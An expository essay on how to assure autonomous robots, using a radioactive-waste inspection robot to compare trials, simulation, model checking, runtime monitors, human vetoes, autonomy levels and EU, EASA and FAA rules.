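
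Abilities that the rules assume a pilot has cause more trouble. No rule tells a pilot to check that both wings are still attached, because any pilot would notice if one fell off. The paper describes a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many apparently unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Software that treated each alert as a separate fault might not have done the same.

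For the waste store, a team could ask experienced inspectors what they would never need to be told. They might mention that a container on its side is an emergency, or that a normally shut door should not be open. But people find it hard to list what they take for granted. The robot may also make mistakes that no inspector would, such as treating a shadow as a wall, and a process based on human licences won't reveal these mistakes.

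A specification must also require useful work. Otherwise, air traffic software could keep aircraft apart by grounding them all, and an inspection robot could avoid collisions by never leaving its dock. The store's specification might require the robot to photograph every container at least once every 30 days. A check against this requirement would also have detected the robot that kept turning back before it reached the farthest row.

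### Trials, simulation, model checking and monitors

Physical trials include effects that nobody thought to model, but Fisher and colleagues note that no team can repeat a trial exactly, because the battery, the robot or the surroundings will have changed. A non-radioactive mock-up of the store can test the robot's mapping, but not how its cameras fail as they absorb radiation. The team can simulate that damage in software if it knows what the damage looks like.

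A simulation can repeat a test run exactly or vary it millions of times, and it may not need to be very realistic to be useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites work by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who found that they could reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test in a low-fidelity simulation. This is encouraging, but finding unknown bugs is harder than reproducing known ones.

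Unlike either method, model checking tries every possibility, but only within a simplified model of the system. Suppose the model for entering a gap has four states of approval (none, requested, given and expired), two states of the link, three positions for the robot, and a gap that is either wide enough or too narrow. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. A model checker explores every combination the robot can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule, such as being in the gap without a valid approval. If it finds one, it lists the steps that led there. For example, the operator might approve entry, the link fails, somebody moves the container, the link returns and the robot drives in. The lost-link contract prevents this by discarding old approvals.

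The number of combinations grows very quickly. Adding the battery charge in whole percentages multiplies the 48 combinations by 101, giving 4,848. Recording whether the robot has inspected each of 40 containers multiplies that by 2⁴⁰, to more than 5,000 trillion. Engineers therefore have to leave details out of the model, and the reliability of the result depends on what they keep. If the model doesn't allow for containers moving while the link is down, the checker will report no problem with the old approval.

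A runtime monitor checks whether the real robot follows a rule while it operates. One such tool, ROSMonitoring, intercepts messages between a robot's software components and passes them on only if they satisfy the rule. Most monitors report a violation only after it has happened, which is too late if the violation is a collision. They also check only what occurs, so a year without violations doesn't prove that the robot will keep following the rule.

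These methods work best together. Fisher's group describes a robot that handed objects to people. Simulation showed that its gripper sometimes dropped them, while trials with people showed that some sensors missed things they should have detected. The researchers used both findings to improve their mathematical model and their simulator. Without these corrections, they could have proved properties that held only for a gripper that never slipped.

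### A copilot with a proof

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) gives a detailed example of a verified decision-making agent, a software copilot for a simulated air taxi. The aircraft gets its position from satellite navigation, a laser scanner and an inertial unit, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. Tall buildings can make the satellite signal unreliable. The copilot compares the three positions and warns the pilot if one sensor disagrees with the others. It operates at PACT level 3, changing sensor if the pilot accepts the warning.

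The researchers first modelled the pilot, the copilot and the sensors as components, each with stated assumptions and guarantees. They proved that if every component meets its guarantees, the whole system has certain properties. For example, the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees with the warning. They then automatically translated the copilot's rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv and proved that the copilot itself does not change sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees.

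The proof about the whole arrangement assumes that the pilot responds to every warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing responses for later work, along with hardware failures and learning. The proof therefore doesn't cover a pilot who fails to respond, and PACT levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the system acts in that case.

The work on the copilot also used a description of how the simulated aircraft behaves. Without it, the checker produced impossible cases, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle. It also produced a case in which the sensors went wrong and recovered before the copilot had diagnosed the fault. That seems quite possible between tall buildings, so a description that excludes it may make the problem too easy.

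Faulty perception is a more serious omission. The model counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. If two sensors agree on the same wrong position, the copilot will warn the pilot about the sensor that is right. If the pilot accepts the warning, the aircraft switches from a correct position reading to a wrong one without breaking the proved rule.

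The work was still worthwhile because it exposed nine errors: five in the copilot's design, one in its requirements, two in the translation and one in the behaviour expected of the pilot. One design error was that the copilot didn't check that the new sensor was reliable before recommending it. The rule about the pilot's agreement can hold despite this error because the rule doesn't concern the quality of the replacement.

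Another error, in a variable's type, caused the checker to accept properties that should have failed. Users of such a tool should therefore also test it with statements known to be false. If it accepts both that the robot can enter a gap without approval and that it can't, the model contains an error.

### Learned components

Engineers can read and translate the copilot's explicit rules, but a neural network has no such rules. Luckcuck recommends explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, and neural networks for tasks such as recognising objects. The system's design should then stop a network's mistake from spreading to the robot's overall behaviour.

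Researchers can prove some things about a trained network. For example, they might prove that changing every pixel of one photograph by up to 2% never changes the answer from "corroded" to "sound". Such a proof takes a great deal of computation for a large network, and it covers only small changes to that photograph. Nobody can prove that the network recognises corrosion in general, because nobody can define corrosion as a formula for pixels. Researchers therefore have to estimate the network's accuracy by testing it on sample photographs.

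| Claim about the inspection robot | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| It never enters a gap without a valid approval | Proof about the rules, then tests that the software matches the model |
| It discards approvals given before the link failed | Proof, then tests |
| Its speed stays below the cap | Proof about the limiter, then tests of the brakes and motors |
| It measures a gap to within 2 centimetres | Samples from the store |
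| It recognises a corroded container | Samples |
| Operators refuse a wrong proposal | Samples of operators |

Sampling requires many test cases when errors must be rare. To show with 95% confidence that a network errs less than once in 1,000 cases, a team needs about 3,000 independent cases without an error. For once in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Retraining the network can invalidate these results, because the tests were run on the earlier version.

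Recent language and vision models have made this problem more pressing because they let a robot attempt tasks that nobody has specifically tested. *ARC* cites a 2025 benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, in which researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, respected the physical limits of a particular robot. When the models had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together, all of them broke the constraints at least 30% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken them, so the figure is a poor guide to current performance. Even if a newer model did much better, the benchmark would cover only a sample of situations, and the model might do worse in a real waste store.

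Quartey (2026) argues in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that greater capability does not by itself provide assurance, and that learned policies give weak guarantees about what will happen and why. He proposes making learned components produce explicit statements that a person or a planner can check. His LIMP system turns an instruction into explicit task constraints and lets people inspect the robot's interpretation. His PACTS system, which is unrelated to PACT, learns skills that predict their own effects as well as the robot's movements. The robot can use these predictions to monitor its progress and replan if something goes wrong.

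With an approach like LIMP, an operator who typed "check the rusty containers" could see which containers the robot had selected before it left the dock. A model checker could confirm that the plan stayed out of closed aisles. But the selection would still depend on a learned judgement of what looks rusty, so the plan could satisfy every rule and still omit the container that most needed checking. Quartey claims only that people can assess such robots under the assumptions of their models.

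### What an independent monitor can and cannot limit

If engineers can't prove that a learned component is correct, they can still limit the effects of its errors. Suppose a robot 75 centimetres wide uses a neural network to estimate the width of gaps from camera images, and a separate laser scanner to measure them. A simple monitor stops the robot if the scanner measures a gap narrower than 85 centimetres. Engineers can prove that the monitor's rule is correct and test the scanner thoroughly without understanding the network.

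Suppose the network misjudges 5% of gaps, and the monitor misses 2% of those mistakes. If the two fail independently, the robot will enter a gap wrongly in 0.1% of cases. But if half the network's mistakes are due to dust that also blinds the scanner, the monitor misses that half, and the rate rises to 0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02), or about 2.6%. The monitor then prevents only about half of the wrong entries, instead of 98%.

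The monitor must also check the gap when the robot is at least one stopping distance away, because a check made when the tracks are already inside is too late. A monitor that can only stop the robot won't make it visit the farthest row, so the operator still needs the list of neglected containers after each round.

### How the evidence changes from PACT 0 to 5

Driving past a container that sticks out into the aisle is at level 3 by default. The next table shows what the team would have to demonstrate for each of the other levels.

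| Level | What the robot does | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Commanded | Follows the operator's steering | The picture is clear, commands arrive promptly, the robot stops if they cease, and the operator can drive through gaps |
| 1 At Call | Also gives the clearance when asked | The measurement is accurate, and the operator knows its margin of error |
| 2 Advisory | Also recommends whether to go | The advice is usually right, and operators notice when it isn't |
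| 3 In Support | Drives through once the operator approves | It steers safely through the gap and never enters without a current approval, and operators refuse wrong proposals |
| 4 Direct Support | Drives through unless the operator stops it | Its judgement is acceptable even if nobody answers, and a veto can reach it in time |
| 5 Automatic | Drives through without waiting | Its judgement is acceptable by itself in all permitted conditions, and a monitor limits the remaining errors |

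As a robot's autonomy increases, the evidence needed to assure it changes more in kind than in amount. At level 0, most of the evidence concerns the operator and the link to the robot. At level 5, the robot can get through a gap without a good picture on the operator's console, but the team has to know how well it judges gaps in dust and poor light. The largest step is from level 3 to level 4, because at level 4 the robot can enter a gap on its own judgement.

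The autonomy level alone doesn't determine how much assurance work a robot needs. At level 5, a few days of testing might be enough for the obstacle stop, while a planner that weighs battery charge against uninspected containers could need months.

### Whether a human veto is enough

A maker might object that an operator who can always say no will stop the robot's bad choices, so only the operator and the stop button need assurance.

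A working veto can greatly reduce the testing a robot needs. Suppose the store will accept one wrong entry in every 1,000 proposals. If operators refuse 90% of wrong proposals, the robot can be wrong once in 100. Demonstrating that rate takes about 300 error-free trials, instead of the 3,000 needed without a veto.

But the saving depends on the operators, who may become less vigilant as the robot improves. If they see one wrong proposal in 100 instead of one in 20, they may refuse only 70% of the wrong ones. Three proposals in 1,000 would then end in a wrong entry, three times the limit. The team can't calculate the operators' share without knowing the robot's error rate, so it has to measure both.

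A veto is also useless when the link fails, and it cannot correct an omission, such as the robot never proposing to visit a neglected row. Operators can veto wrongly too. In Bhattacharyya and colleagues' model, the proved rule protects the pilot's authority but does not ensure the aircraft's safety. It requires the aircraft to stay on a faulty sensor if the pilot rejects a correct warning.

The team should therefore count the operator's veto as one safeguard, with a measured success rate and known gaps. The team can mostly leave the robot's choices out of the assurance argument only at levels 0 and 1, where the robot proposes nothing unless asked.

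### What current rules require

For robots sold in the European Union, the main change is the Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, and some summaries still do. Where relevant, the regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that lets a supervisor receive information from the machine remotely. The supervisor can also use it to stop or start the machine, or to move it to a safe position, but not to drive it around. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

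That last condition could conflict with a lost-link contract. If the link fails, the supervisor no longer receives information, so an assessor might conclude that the robot must stop where it is. Its designers might reply that it reaches a safe position by driving back to the dock. Stopping could leave the robot in a radioactive aisle, so a team planning to sell such a robot should settle this with the assessor before fixing the contract.

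The regulation also covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour". These systems must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must always be able to correct the machine. The systems must record data on safety-related decisions and keep it available for a year. An independent body must assess any safety component that relies on self-evolving behaviour from machine learning. The wording leaves it unclear whether a network that engineers train and then freeze counts as self-evolving.

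The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. It covers machine learning at levels 1 and 2 of EASA's scale but not level 3, the most autonomous, so applicants can't rely on it to get a level 3 function approved. EASA has also distinguished controlling an aircraft from commanding it. ASTM quotes an earlier EASA opinion that "a human is always in command", even if automation flies the aircraft.

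The FAA's 2025 framework for the United States sets out non-binding principles for later discussion with industry. The rigour of the evidence should match the risk that is acceptable for the operation. A system performing a task that is autonomous in the FAA's sense must respond appropriately in all possible operating conditions, because nobody can step in. The maker must design for how pilots can be expected to behave, and one integrator must take responsibility for the whole system, including ground stations and outside services. A similar rule for the inspection robot would prevent its maker and the supplier of the radio link from blaming each other.

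The FAA also advises against words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead people about what a system can do. Someone who reads that a robot is a "team member" may expect it to point out an open door, as a human teammate would.

### ARC's limits on autonomy

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on how autonomous a robot may be. *ARC*, which the company Wybe Labs published in September 2026, proposes one. It gives permission to a particular robot for one class of task at one site. A robot permitted to carry meals in a care home would need separate permission in a private house, and evidence from the care home would not count towards it. The next table gives *ARC*'s limits for contact with people and for learning.

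| Condition | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|
| It helps people physically | A2, supervised autonomy, with live supervision |
| It takes part in clinical procedures | A1, assisted execution |
| Its software stays frozen, or changes only through tested releases | A4, limited high autonomy |
| It learns at the site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| It learns from other robots without approval at each site | A2, supervised autonomy |

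The inspection robot does not touch people, so it could operate at up to A4 if its software is frozen. If its container planner started learning from operators' corrections, the limit would fall to A3, even if learning could change only the order of visits. This rule is blunt, but a site manager can apply it without understanding the planner.

To qualify for A3 in an institution with people nearby, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It must also handle at least 98% of exceptions by its agreed fallback procedure and have no unresolved near-misses or injuries. Wybe Labs acknowledges that nobody has validated these figures.

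The limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows only one intervention in 400 hours, which is too little evidence to establish the rate. At 95% confidence, a robot with one intervention in 400 hours could have a true rate as high as about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. A robot whose true rate is three times the limit would pass about one time in five. Showing that the true rate is below 0.25 per 100 hours would take about 1,200 hours with no interventions.

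ARC's most useful idea is that permission lapses automatically. If the robot stops meeting its conditions, its permission is suspended and its autonomy drops by one level. A near-miss or minor injury also suspends the permission, and a serious injury revokes it. But a robot that drops from A3 to A2 needs closer supervision, and the drop may happen at night when nobody is at the console. Unless the site has someone on call, the only safe response is for the robot to stop work.
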